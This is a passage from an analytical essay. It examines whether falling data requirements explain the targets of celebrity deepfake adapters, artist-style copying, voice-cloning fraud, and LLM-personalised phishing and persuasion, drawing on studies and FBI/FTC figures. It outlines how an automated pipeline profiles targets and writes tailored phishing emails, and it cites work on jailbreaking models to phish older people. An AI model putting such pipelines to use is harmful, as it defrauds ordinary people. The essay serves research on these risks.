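Uploads rose steeply while the number of photographs per model stayed about the same. Almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models appeared in December 2024. Hawkins and colleagues noticed a jump in August 2024, when a company released a better open image generator. Guidance on Civitai for fine-tuning that generator still recommended 20 to 30 pictures, so better quality is a more likely cause of the jump than a lower data requirement.

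### Audience taste or available photographs

The need for 20 photographs can't by itself explain such a strong preference for famous people. In the invented country used earlier to illustrate exposure, 30% of people had 20 photographs. If only 1% of the models there depicted private people, the models' makers would have had to choose each public figure almost 6,000 times as often as each exposed private person.

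The audience probably explains much of this, as with publicly posted face swaps, since few strangers want a model of somebody's classmate. Uploaders seem to have cared more about recognition than money. The "Celebrity" models had earned about $1,500 in tips altogether, an average of four cents per model, but Civitai had a leaderboard for people who made them.

Sharing an adapter also lets many people use one person's work, as sharing facesets did on MrDeepFakes. The "Celebrity" models averaged more than 400 downloads each, while an adapter of a classmate may have only one user. Shared adapters would therefore mostly depict celebrities even if everyone had 20 photographs online.

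Cui and colleagues collected the models linked on 4chan's Adult Requests board and found 864 sexual ones made to depict a particular person. Of these, 98.6% depicted female celebrities, though three quarters of the board's requests were for people who weren't celebrities. Cui and colleagues argue that sites where makers decide what to publish favour famous targets because these get more attention, and that requests better show whom users want to target.

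Some people also train adapters of private people without publishing them. In the other 4chan community, studied by Medeiros and colleagues, guides linked to 156 adapters of 141 female celebrities. One member claimed to have followed the guides to make an adapter of every girl they knew. This anonymous boast is weak evidence, but it shows why nobody can work out from counts of shared models how many private people have had adapters made of them.

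Requests on Civitai are harder to reconcile with this explanation. In late 2023 the site began letting users offer a reward, or "bounty", for a model or image they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. Most were for adapters, and the average payment was between $5 and $6. Real people were the subject of 323 bounties, 289 of them for women. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers. If requests always reflected an interest in private people, these should have looked more like the requests on 4chan.

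Civitai's users may have preferred celebrities, or they may have been embarrassed to ask for anyone else. A bounty was public and tied to an account, and other users could question it. When users questioned one bounty, the requester replied that the pictures showed his wife. Someone who wanted an adapter also needed a set of photographs, while a 4chan user could post a single photograph. The data hypothesis predicts this contrast between the two sites, but users' preferences or embarrassment could also produce it.

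404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one bounty for a person with no significant public presence online.

### What changed when Civitai banned real people

Civitai prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. Under pressure from payment companies, the site went much further in spring 2025, making content depicting real people harder to find and stopping its creators from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai then lost its card processor, with payments due to stop on 23 May. On 22 May, it announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, whether a celebrity, an influencer or a private individual, and said this was a condition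 for continuing talks with payment partners.

The site deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had organised to save them, and more than 5,000 soon reappeared on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". About a tenth of the number deleted therefore remained available, not counting copies on people's own computers.

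A year later, Wang and colleagues searched eight model-sharing sites by keyword and found 935 models of real people. They counted only models whose descriptions advertised a harmful use, so they would have missed most models with uninformative names. The drop from 50,000 to 935 is therefore weak evidence of how many still exist. On an archive popular with the Adult Requests board, Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the shared models had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

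The ban seems to have made some models harder to find. Medeiros and colleagues quote a forum member who couldn't find adapters of two particular women and complained in July 2025 that people now had to make new celebrity adapters privately. But this mostly helps people famous enough for strangers to have shared models of them. Someone who wants a fake of a classmate can still train an adapter privately or use a tool that needs only one photograph.

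The ban also narrowed the difference in effort between faking an actress and faking a classmate, because it removed ready-made models. Private people could therefore make up a larger share of victims even if the total number of victims falls and the data requirement stays the same. Anyone who treats a change in who is targeted as a sign of better technology would first need to rule out this effect.

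### Copying an artist's style

The same methods can imitate an artist's style, with the data requirement measured in that artist's works. In September 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on a site that collected them, compared with about 2,000 at most for Picasso's. Users didn't have to supply any of Rutkowski's paintings, because the generator had already learned from pictures captioned with his name.

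An image generator can imitate an artist by name only if its pretraining data includes enough captioned pictures by that artist. Verma, Rassin and colleagues estimated in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) that a generator needs a few hundred pictures to imitate a face or a style by name.

Fine-tuning let users supply the missing pictures themselves. In autumn 2022, about two months after the DreamBooth paper, a student in Canada used the method on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert, a Los Angeles illustrator much less known than Rutkowski, and published the resulting model. Mengert told the writer Andy Baio, who reported the case on his blog, Waxy, that it felt invasive to see her name on the tool. The 32 pictures were enough for the student, a stranger who liked the look of her work, but Mengert thought the model picked up her colours and brush textures without the choices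 she would make in drawing a character.

Between the Rutkowski and Mengert cases, users became able to supply the data themselves. Imitation had depended on what the developer happened to collect, but now anyone with a folder of Mengert's work could imitate her. This quick change seems to fit the data hypothesis, but a higher data requirement might not have protected her once users could add pictures to the generator, because a working illustrator often has hundreds online.

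A stranger has little use for an unknown person's face but may like an unknown illustrator's style, so shared models of obscure artists' styles should appear sooner than shared models of private people's faces. Mengert's case fits this, but there seems to be no count of style adapters by artist to test it. One of the most popular adapters on Civitai, downloaded more than 520,000 times by January 2025, offers styles that its title describes as not belonging to artists. Many users may want a certain look regardless of whose it is.

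Attempts to protect artists have had limited success since then. A version of the generator released in November 2022 responded much less well to Rutkowski's name, but by the following summer users had trained an adapter to restore his style. In 2023 researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a program that makes faint changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that simple steps such as enlarging the pictures with software before training defeated this kind of protection. Artists also can't protect copies that other people have already saved.

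## Voice cloning and fraud, from hours of speech to seconds

Scammers usually copy one person's voice to take money from someone else. This makes it harder to test whether falling data requirements predict how widely the fraud will spread, because a lower requirement increases the number of people scammers can imitate, while crime statistics count the people who paid.

### What each extra recording added in 2018

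A single-speaker system needed 20 hours of recordings, but training one model on many speakers reduced the amount needed for each voice. Arık and colleagues cite an earlier system that learned 108 voices from about 20 minutes of speech each, though it could speak only in those voices. In 2018 the same researchers tried to add new voices to an already trained model, using one to ten short recordings of each person.

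Their general model takes a text and a short list of numbers that identifies the speaker, and produces the audio $f(t; W, e)$. Here $t$ is the text, $e$ is the speaker's list, and $W$ stands for about 25 million settings that all speakers share. To copy a new voice, the software has to find a suitable $e$, and it may also adjust $W$.

*Speaker adaptation* does this by fine-tuning. The software generates the sentences in the target's recordings, measures how much the result differs from the real audio, and adjusts $e$, or both $e$ and $W$, to reduce the difference. *Speaker encoding* uses an identity encoder to estimate $e$ directly from the recordings. When Arık and colleagues trained the encoder and the general model together, the encoder tended to produce an average voice, which is never badly wrong for anyone. They therefore trained the general model first, then taught the encoder to predict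 the values of $e$ that the model had learned for its training speakers. Afterwards they could fine-tune the two together, still using only recordings of people other than the target.

Listeners rated the naturalness of the copies out of 5, with a margin of error of about 0.1:

| Method | 1 recording | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, changing only the speaker's list | 2.27 | 2.38 | 2.43 | 2.46 | 2.67 |
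| Adaptation, changing the whole model | 2.32 | 2.87 | 2.98 | 2.67 | 3.16 |
| Encoder | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.75 | 2.79 |
| Encoder, fine-tuned together with the general model | 2.93 | 3.02 | 2.97 | 2.93 | 2.99 |

Adapting the whole model benefits most from extra recordings because it adjusts the most settings. A single sentence can't determine 25 million settings, so the model may learn incidental features of that recording along with the voice. Arık and colleagues had to stop the training early to limit this. Ten recordings make it easier to separate the voice from those features. The target's recordings were also cleaner than the ones used in pretraining, so learning from more of them improved the sound quality.

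With the encoder, more recordings barely make the speech sound more natural, because the general model stays the same. They only improve the encoder's estimate of the speaker's 512 numbers, which makes the copy slightly more similar to the target.

Genuine recordings scored 4.66, far above every copy. The general model scored only 2.61 even when it didn't have to copy a new voice, so a shortage of recordings was not the main problem. In a second experiment, Arık and colleagues pretrained the model on cleaner speech from 84 people and adapted it to new voices. Naturalness was 3.40 with 20 recordings and 3.38 with 100, while similarity rose only from 3.01 to 3.14 out of 4. A celebrity with 100 recordings online was therefore hardly easier to copy than someone with 20. Better copies required a better general model, which would make both people easier to imitate.

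### Recordings from outside the laboratory

These experiments used people reading sentences aloud in good conditions. A fraudster is more likely to have a video with music, wind or other people talking. In *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Low-Quality Samples*, Jung and Kim (2020) tested noisy audio of this kind, using a recording of Barack Obama with camera shutters clicking in the background. An earlier team had used about three hours of his public speech, while Jung and Kim used six clips that they said totalled about 30 seconds.

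When the encoder worked directly from the noisy clips, the copy was hard to understand. Removing noise from the clips first made the words intelligible. The strongest noise removal damaged the clips, whose quality listeners rated 1.17, but it led to the best copy, rated 2.33 compared with 1.67 without noise removal. The encoder only had to learn the voice from the clips, so losing some of the words didn't matter much.

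Performed speech was also harder to clone. One target was reading a children's book in an exaggerated way, and the encoder's copies scored 1.67 to 1.83 for similarity, against 2.50 for adaptation. With a speaker who read in a monotone, the encoder did at least as well as adaptation. Only six people rated the recordings, so small differences mean little. But the results suggest that in 2020 far fewer people had 30 seconds of *usable* speech online than had 30 seconds of any speech.

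Unlike the encoder, adaptation also needs a transcript of each recording. A fraudster could easily type out ten sentences for one target, but doing so for thousands of people would be a lot of work.

### Better copies from the same few seconds

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers published *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, which described a system that could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Listeners rated its copies 4.38 out of 5 for similarity and genuine recordings 4.50. The gap was 0.12 points, down from 1.30 for the copies Jia and colleagues made from five seconds of speech in 2018, although the listeners and test conditions differed.

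The Microsoft system turns sound into a sequence of codes from a fixed set, much as writing turns speech into letters. Given a three-second clip and a new text, it predicts the codes for the same person reading that text next, similar to how a language model continues a paragraph. The researchers pretrained it on 60,000 hours of English speech. It often preserved the clip's emotion and background sound as well as the voice.

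Automatic similarity tests have become less informative as voice copies have improved. These tests use a speaker-recognition network to calculate how close two recordings are. *Seed-TTS* (2024), a ByteDance paper, reported a score of 0.762 for English copies and 0.730 for other genuine recordings of the same people. The copies were closer to the original clips because a copy imitates the tone of the clip, while people change their tone from one recording to the next. A higher score therefore no longer shows that a copy is more likely to fool someone who knows the speaker.

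Tests with human listeners are more relevant to fraud. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When they heard a single cloned voice, they recognised it as artificial about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. These listeners didn't know the speakers, and a parent hearing their own child's voice might do better. But a parent who gets a frightening call doesn't expect to have to judge whether the voice is real, and a phone line removes much of the detail that could reveal a clone.

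Good copies also became easy to get. In 2025, Consumer Reports tested six commercial voice-cloning services and found that four had no effective technical check that the speaker had agreed, so users could just tick a box.

Text-to-speech is awkward for live calls because somebody has to type each answer, and the delay may sound odd on the phone. *Voice conversion* avoids this by making the caller's own speech sound like the target's while keeping the words and timing. Arık and colleagues noted that conversion systems typically needed many paired recordings of the two speakers, which a swindler could hardly obtain. Newer systems with identity encoders don't need such pairs. The practical data requirement for live calls therefore fell later than one would expect from the headlines about five-second cloning.

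### Voices of company executives

In the best-known early case, in March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed was his superior at the German parent company, and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. He recognised his superior's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The callers rang again to ask for a second payment, but by then he had noticed that a promised refund hadn't arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number.

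The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August, based on an account from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. The insurer believed the callers had used AI, but nobody has published a recording that could confirm this, and a good human impersonator could also have fooled the victim. If the callers did use software, they probably needed far more than five seconds of speech, because listeners could still tell most voices cloned from such short samples apart from the real person.

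The €220,000 fraud is weak evidence for the data hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that swindlers would imitate executives when a good copy took a lot of speech, but a swindler would have chosen an executive anyway, because few other people can order a transfer that large by telephone. Cases from the years when seconds of speech were enough are a better test, and in those swindlers still imitated executives. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. That July, someone using a copy of the voice of Ferrari's chief executive called one of the company's managers. The caller hung up when the manager asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier.

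Obscure employees still aren't the obvious people to imitate in company fraud, even though cloning a voice now takes less recorded speech. The lower requirement may have exposed managers who seldom speak in public, such as a regional finance director with one conference talk online, but there seems to be no count of imitated executives that would show whether it has.

The newest American figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Businesses reported losing $30.3 million in 135 cases of "business email compromise" that involved AI. In this type of fraud, somebody poses as a colleague or supplier, by email or otherwise, to obtain a payment. The average loss in the AI cases was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all 24,768 complaints of this type. Firms may investigate large losses more thoroughly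 and be more likely to discover that AI was involved, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes the fraud more profitable.

The $30.3 million also includes fraud with AI-written emails, which the FBI doesn't separate from fraud with cloned voices. Even if every case had involved a cloned voice, the cases would make up about half a percent of the complaints in the category and 1% of the losses.

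The FBI also describes applicants who disguise their voices in online job interviews, sometimes with lip movements that don't match the sound. They usually want to get into a company's network. Complainants reported losing almost $13 million to employment fraud involving AI. An applicant who only wants to hide their own voice doesn't need to sound like any particular person, so this kind of fraud may require no data about anyone.

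### Calls from a relative in trouble

The data hypothesis should matter most for calls that imitate relatives, because most grandchildren have no public profile. But scammers were already imitating grandchildren without cloning their voices. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* links to a 2014 warning about callers who claim a relative is in financial or legal trouble. WKBW's *Consumers lost more than $1.4 billion to fraud last year* (2019) describes a woman who sent $15,000 to a caller posing as her granddaughter. The caller said, "Grandma help me, I'm in trouble," and claimed to need money to get out of jail. The report doesn't mention cloning, and scammers had little reason to use it in 2018.

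This kind of call works because the victim supplies much of the missing information. A grandmother who hears a young woman crying may think of her granddaughter and say her name, which the caller can then use. Tears and a poor connection explain why the voice sounds strange. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the caller claimed to be in jail or other legal trouble in about half of such complaints from people aged 70 and over in 2018. A supposed lawyer or police officer can then take over the call, so the relative's voice only has to be convincing for a few seconds, and the grandmother never hears it next to the real one.

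The scam was also growing before cheap cloning services existed. The FTC reported in December 2018 that people had lost $41 million in 12 months to impostors posing as family or friends, up 58% from $26 million the year before. ATM Marketplace's *'Grandparent scam' adopts low-tech payoff* (2018) reported that the caller claimed to be a grandchild in about 70% of incidents. The National Consumers League's *2018 Top Scams Report*, based on complaints to the organisation's fraud website, found a 30.61% increase in impostor scams such as this one. So a rise of that size today would not by itself be evidence of cloning.

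By 2023, officials were warning that callers had begun to clone relatives' voices. An FTC alert from that March, quoted in *Officials warn of AI-aided grandparent scams* by Hiya, which sells call-screening services, said a scammer needed only "a short audio clip" and a cloning program. In American Community Media's *As Losses Soar, New Phishing Scams Use Text, AI*, an FTC official said cloning required a 30-second sound file and that AI fraud most often took the form of family emergencies. Neither warning includes an estimate of how many callers used cloned voices.

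The most widely reported case shows how hard it is to establish whether a caller used a cloned voice. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that she had heard her teenage daughter sobbing on the phone while a man threatened her and demanded $1 million. The daughter was safe. DeStefano was certain she had heard her daughter's voice, but victims of the older version of the scam were also convinced by what they heard. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether the voice was a clone or a stranger crying.

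### What the official figures count

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints only in its report for 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It received 22,364 of them, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It would therefore count if the victim only suspected AI, and might not if a cloned voice was so convincing that nobody suspected it. *How Scammers Are Stealing People's Money*, a guide on the U.S. Senate website, warns that it may be difficult to know whether a scam involves AI. The totals also don't separate cloned voices from fake photographs, chatbot conversations and AI-written emails.

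Figures for scams about a relative in trouble are small and come from categories that don't quite match. Tower Federal Credit Union gives the FBI's figures for 2023, and the National Consumers League published its own latest figures in *Top Scams of 2025* (2026).

| Body and period | What it counted | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 12 months to late 2018 | Impostors posing as family or friends | Not given | $41 million |
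| FBI, 2023 | Grandparent scams | About 200 | Nearly $2 million |
| FBI, 2024 | Emergency scams | 357 | $2.7 million |
| FBI, 2025 | "Distress" scams | Not given | Over $5 million |
| National Consumers League, 2025 | Impostors posing as family or friends | 1.62% of its total | Median of $434 |

The FTC's figure for 2018 is about 15 times the FBI's figure for 2024, but this doesn't mean the scam has declined, because the FBI's complaint center concentrates on internet crime. Most of these scams happen by phone, and victims may report them to the FTC or the local police.

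Losses reported to the FBI at least doubled between 2023 and 2025. They rose by more than 85% in 2025 alone, when reported losses from all crime rose by 26%. The FBI gives the 2025 figure in a passage about voice cloning but doesn't make clear whether it includes calls without cloning. If it includes only complaints that mentioned AI, the true increase was larger. There were so few complaints, though, that a handful of large losses could account for much of the change, and publicity about voice cloning may have encouraged more people to report.

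By contrast, complaints to the National Consumers League about people posing as family or friends fell by 1.27% from 2024 to 2025, when anybody could clone a voice cheaply.

The FBI's tables give a rough upper limit on the number of AI-related complaints about impersonated relatives. The bureau files distress scams under "confidence/romance" fraud, and 626 complaints in that category mentioned AI in 2025. Most of these were presumably about fake online partners. The limit is rough because the breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, and because fake kidnappings may appear under extortion instead. Still, known cases of cloned relatives' voices probably number in the hundreds per year at most, among more than a million complaints.

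The real number must be higher, because most victims never complain. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaint-handling organisation. Older Americans reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the assumptions about underreporting. Because the estimate for all fraud against older people spans an eightfold range, a precise figure for voice-cloning fraud alone is unlikely.

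According to the FTC (2026), people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025, about seven times the $488 million they reported for 2018. These figures don't show how much voice cloning has added to fraud either, because many of the costliest cases began with a fake security alert, often one that seemed to come from a bank. Someone posing as a bank's fraud department doesn't need to sound like a particular person, because the customer doesn't know who works there.

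### Surveys by companies that sell protection

Company surveys give far higher numbers. McAfee, which sells security software, surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries for *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023). One in ten said they had received a scam call with a cloned voice, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. Of those targeted, 77% said they had lost money.

If these answers held across the United States, about 26 million adults would have received such a call and 20 million would have lost money. Suppose only 4.8% of victims complained to anyone official, and the FBI received only one in ten of those complaints. Its 357 complaints about emergency scams in 2024 would then represent about 74,000 victims, whether or not the scammers used a cloned voice. The survey implies 270 times as many. The survey included calls from any year, while the FBI figure covers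 only 2024, but cheap cloning was only months old when McAfee ran the survey.

McAfee's respondents had no reliable way to know whether a voice was cloned. Some may have counted recorded sales calls, ordinary impostors or the robotic voices that many companies use. People who said they knew a victim also shouldn't be added to the count of victims, because one widely discussed case in a town or family can produce dozens of such answers. McAfee's figures are better evidence of how worried people were than of how many calls used cloning.

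The evidence is consistent with anything from a small share to a majority of family-emergency calls using a cloned voice. The share can't be worked out from the total number of scams, because callers who used to imitate grandchildren themselves may have switched to software. Clones could then be common even though the number of victims had barely changed. The flat complaint figures are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that cloning has greatly increased this kind of fraud than against the idea that many callers use it.

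### Famous voices, ordinary victims

Investment fraud, which a lower data requirement does little to help, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses reported by the FBI. Some swindlers use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives or other trusted figures to recruit people into fake investment clubs. Others use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once. The FBI gives no separate figure for losses from these impersonations.

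A well-known investor has hours of interviews online, more than enough even for the methods that preceded cloning from a few seconds of speech. One clone of the investor's voice can also appear in an advertisement that reaches millions of people, so the cost of making it hardly matters. Better advertising tools or more realistic video could double the number of private individuals cheated this way without any change in the amount of speech needed.

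| Voice copied | Who loses money | Reported US losses, 2025 | What a lower data requirement changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity or famous investor | Members of the public | Part of the $632 million in AI-related investment fraud | Very little, since hours of speech are already public |
| An executive | The executive's company | Part of the $30 million in AI-related business email compromise | Managers who rarely speak in public become possible to imitate |
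| A relative | The family | Part or all of the $5 million in distress scams | Many private people become possible to imitate |

The hypothesis therefore applies most directly to the row with the smallest reported losses. Underreporting probably doesn't reverse the order. Even if true losses from distress scams were ten times the reported figure and investment fraud were fully reported, distress scams would still cost less than a tenth as much. The comparison could change if only a small part of the investment fraud involved a copied voice. Distress scams also cause harm beyond lost money, as DeStefano's case shows.

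If cloning were common, the relatives whom callers imitate should have more speech online than other people their age, because cloning requires recordings of the voice. A caller who just cries into the phone needs no recordings and can pose as anybody's grandchild. The FBI's published tables can't be used to check this, because they break down complaints by type of crime and by the complainant's age and state, but include nothing about the person imitated.

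A caller without a cloned voice can try any grandmother and let her supply the grandchild's name. A caller who has cloned a student's voice has to reach that student's grandmother, and so needs to know more about the family. This limits the use of cloning unless software can collect those facts as easily as it copies the voice.

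## Phishing, persuasion and identification from a few personal facts

A language model can look up facts about a family for a caller with a cloned voice, and it can also write to the family directly. For text, the data requirement is the number of facts a tool needs about a person to write to them convincingly. That number is often tiny, since an employer and a field of work may be enough. But it was also tiny before language models, so text doesn't fit the data hypothesis well.

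### How software writes to a stranger

Phishing emails try to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested personalised phishing emails on the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026).

Their software started with only an email address, searched the web for it and read the first five pages it found. Language models then discarded anything unrelated to the person, summarised the rest as a profile, chose a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser, and wrote the email. The profile could be short because pretraining supplies most of what such an email contains. A model trained on thousands of conference invitations needs only a researcher's field to invent an event they might attend.

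The search found public information about 4,010 of the employees, or 51.8%. Direct measurements of this share are rare. The share may be lower among working people in general, because universities list their staff online. For these employees, 51.8% is probably an underestimate, since the software didn't search social networks such as LinkedIn and Facebook.

### What tailoring adds

About 4% of the people who received a generic email clicked its link, whether a person or a language model had written it. For emails the software had tailored, the click rate was 10.4% of those delivered, or 10.0% of those sent. Czybik and colleagues report the second figure and conclude that tailoring almost triples the click rate.

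The true effect is probably smaller. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, while all the tailored ones went to employees who had some. A few hundred employees with public information also received generic emails, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Public information found | Clicked a tailored email | Clicked a generic email |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not sent | 3.6% |
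| Short profile | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium profile | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long profile | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| All with a profile | 10.4% | 5.9% |

Among people with a profile, tailoring multiplied clicks by about 1.8. Only 32 of them clicked a generic email, so the true figure could be from about 1.25 to 2.5. The emails also differed in subject. One generic email was a password warning and the other was a staff survey, while the tailored ones mostly offered invitations and collaborations, which people may prefer to open even without tailoring.

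A researcher who used the same kind of information to tailor 100 emails by hand got clicks from 24.2% of recipients, so the software could have made much better use of the facts it had. It ran on fairly small, self-hosted models, and a stronger model might narrow the gap.

In an earlier and much smaller experiment, fully automated phishing emails got as many clicks as emails written by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, into four groups. Ordinary scam emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, emails by human experts from 54%, fully automated emails from 54%, and automated emails that a person had checked from 56%.

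The experts had sent everyone in their group the same invitation to apply for interdisciplinary research jobs. They needed to know little more than that the recipients studied or worked at a university. The software used each person's projects, interests and colleagues, and did no better. With about 25 people in each group, chance could move these rates by almost 20 points either way, so the extra facts may have helped somewhat. But one well-chosen fact was enough to fool many people.

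Models seem to have become better at using a few facts. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of 112 people, found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed by hand. Such an improvement would be a performance effect, meaning a better result from the same amount of data, though the two studies used different volunteers and emails.

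### Whether more facts help

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a data-to-performance curve for phishing. They asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs, had GPT-4o write emails using different amounts of this information, and asked the workers what they would do with each email.

When the model was given only their workplace, people said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. Adding their name and job title raised this to 36.4%, and adding their responsibilities made almost no difference (36.3%). Also adding a coworker's name and a shared project raised it to 43.0%, the only level that differed clearly from the first. The participants were answering a survey and knew the emails were fake, so the differences between levels are more informative than the rates.

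Phishing emails work fairly well with little personal data, and additional data improves them slowly. Emails based only on the target's workplace got about three quarters of the clicks that emails based on the fullest profile did. Even the workplace isn't always necessary. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails from shared templates to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them clicked at least one. An attacker who accepts a modest success rate therefore needs little more than an email address, so the data requirement can't fall any further.

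More facts can also make an email worse. In Francia and colleagues' survey, a third of the comments about personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One email mentioned lesson plans to someone who didn't write any.

Something similar may explain why the university employees with the longest profiles clicked tailored emails least. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the model paraphrased more when it had more material, so its emails followed the facts less closely. Their measurements only weakly support this, since the typical email reused 17% of a long profile's words and 18% of a shorter one's. People with many public pages may also receive more real invitations and so recognise fake ones more easily.

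### The falling cost of research

The necessary facts were always few and often public. The main change is in how long it takes to find and use them. *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from the Berlin institute BIFOLD, describes research by hand as the barrier that language models are removing. Two of the researchers on the university experiment work at BIFOLD.

When Heiding and colleagues timed themselves on four targets, research took about 23 minutes per target and writing took another 10. Their software did both for about four cents. In the university experiment, the researcher working by hand had a limit of seven minutes per email, and the software cost less than three cents per email. At the measured click rates, each click took 29 minutes of an expert's time by hand or cost about 30 cents by machine.

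The data cost $c_{\text{data}}$ and the faking cost $c_{\text{fake}}$ fell sharply, while the data requirement $d^*$ hardly changed. This turns what Herley calls a non-scalable attack into a scalable one. At three cents per target, a swindler can write to the laboratory technician as well as the finance director. The data hypothesis predicts this effect, but someone watching only the data requirement would have missed the change.

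Tailoring phishing messages took little effort even before today's language models, at least when the targets posted regularly on social media. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a 2018 system by Seymour and Tully that wrote messages about topics from the target's posts. In one experiment, between 30% and 66% of recipients clicked. Newer models can work from a staff page or a conference programme, so attackers can also target people who post nothing themselves.

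### Who receives tailored emails

If ordinary employees once received few tailored phishing emails because the labour cost too much, they should now receive a growing share of them. But Francia and colleagues conclude that industry reports measure phishing too differently to show whether it is becoming more targeted. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which the security company Barracuda Networks linked 66% of data breaches to spear phishing, which made up only 0.1% of phishing emails. These figures might serve as a baseline from before cheap tailoring became common, but they don't show what jobs the recipients had.

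Criminals have started to use the technique. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, reports that a criminal phishing service used AI both to personalise attacks and to send more of them, and that its AI-enabled attacks rose by 1,380% in 2026. Lipson's *Spear-phishing*, an October 2026 article for the British consumer group Which?, gives a first-person account of being targeted. But we can't tell who received the attacks from a rise in their number, or how common they are from one account.

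Phishing has harmed ordinary people for decades, so a victim without a public profile isn't evidence of anything new. The experiments show that software can cheaply tailor emails to ordinary employees and that some of them will click. But a click is several steps away from a loss, and the experiments don't measure how many people have lost money because an email was tailored.

### Persuasion with six facts

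An AI system might also use personal facts to change someone's opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4 on topics that varied in how strongly people held opinions about them. Some opponents received facts about the participant. According to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*, these were gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation.

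When GPT-4 had these facts and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Salvi and colleagues also report this as an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement after the debate, which is equivalent because 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to one. The confidence interval for that increase runs from 26% to 161%, which corresponds to GPT-4 being more persuasive in between 56% and 72% of these comparisons.

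Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found less reason to worry about personal data, because personalisation increased persuasiveness less than further training or better instructions did. In three experiments with 76,977 people, they tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%.

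The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. The 64.4% figure comes from comparing GPT-4, when given personal facts, with human opponents, so it combines the effect of the facts with any advantage GPT-4 has over people in general. Isolating the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with one another, which shows how much each change adds.

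The percentages also measure different things. If a conversation normally moves someone's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% improvement moves it by about 15. An 81% increase in the odds of beating a human opponent could come from a much smaller shift, if it was consistent. Salvi and colleagues also had 900 participants across 12 conditions, an average of 75 per condition, which makes it hard to measure a small effect of personal facts precisely. The larger study is therefore the better guide to how much personalisation adds, at least in political conversations.

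The data hypothesis hardly applies here. A model can persuade people without any information about them, and political campaigns have always addressed ordinary voters, so there was no earlier period when only famous people were exposed. Progress in training models to persuade would be a more relevant warning sign. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which suggests how such systems could mislead people. But both studies measured the opinions of research participants, so they show only that this kind of harm is possible.

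### Identifying a writer

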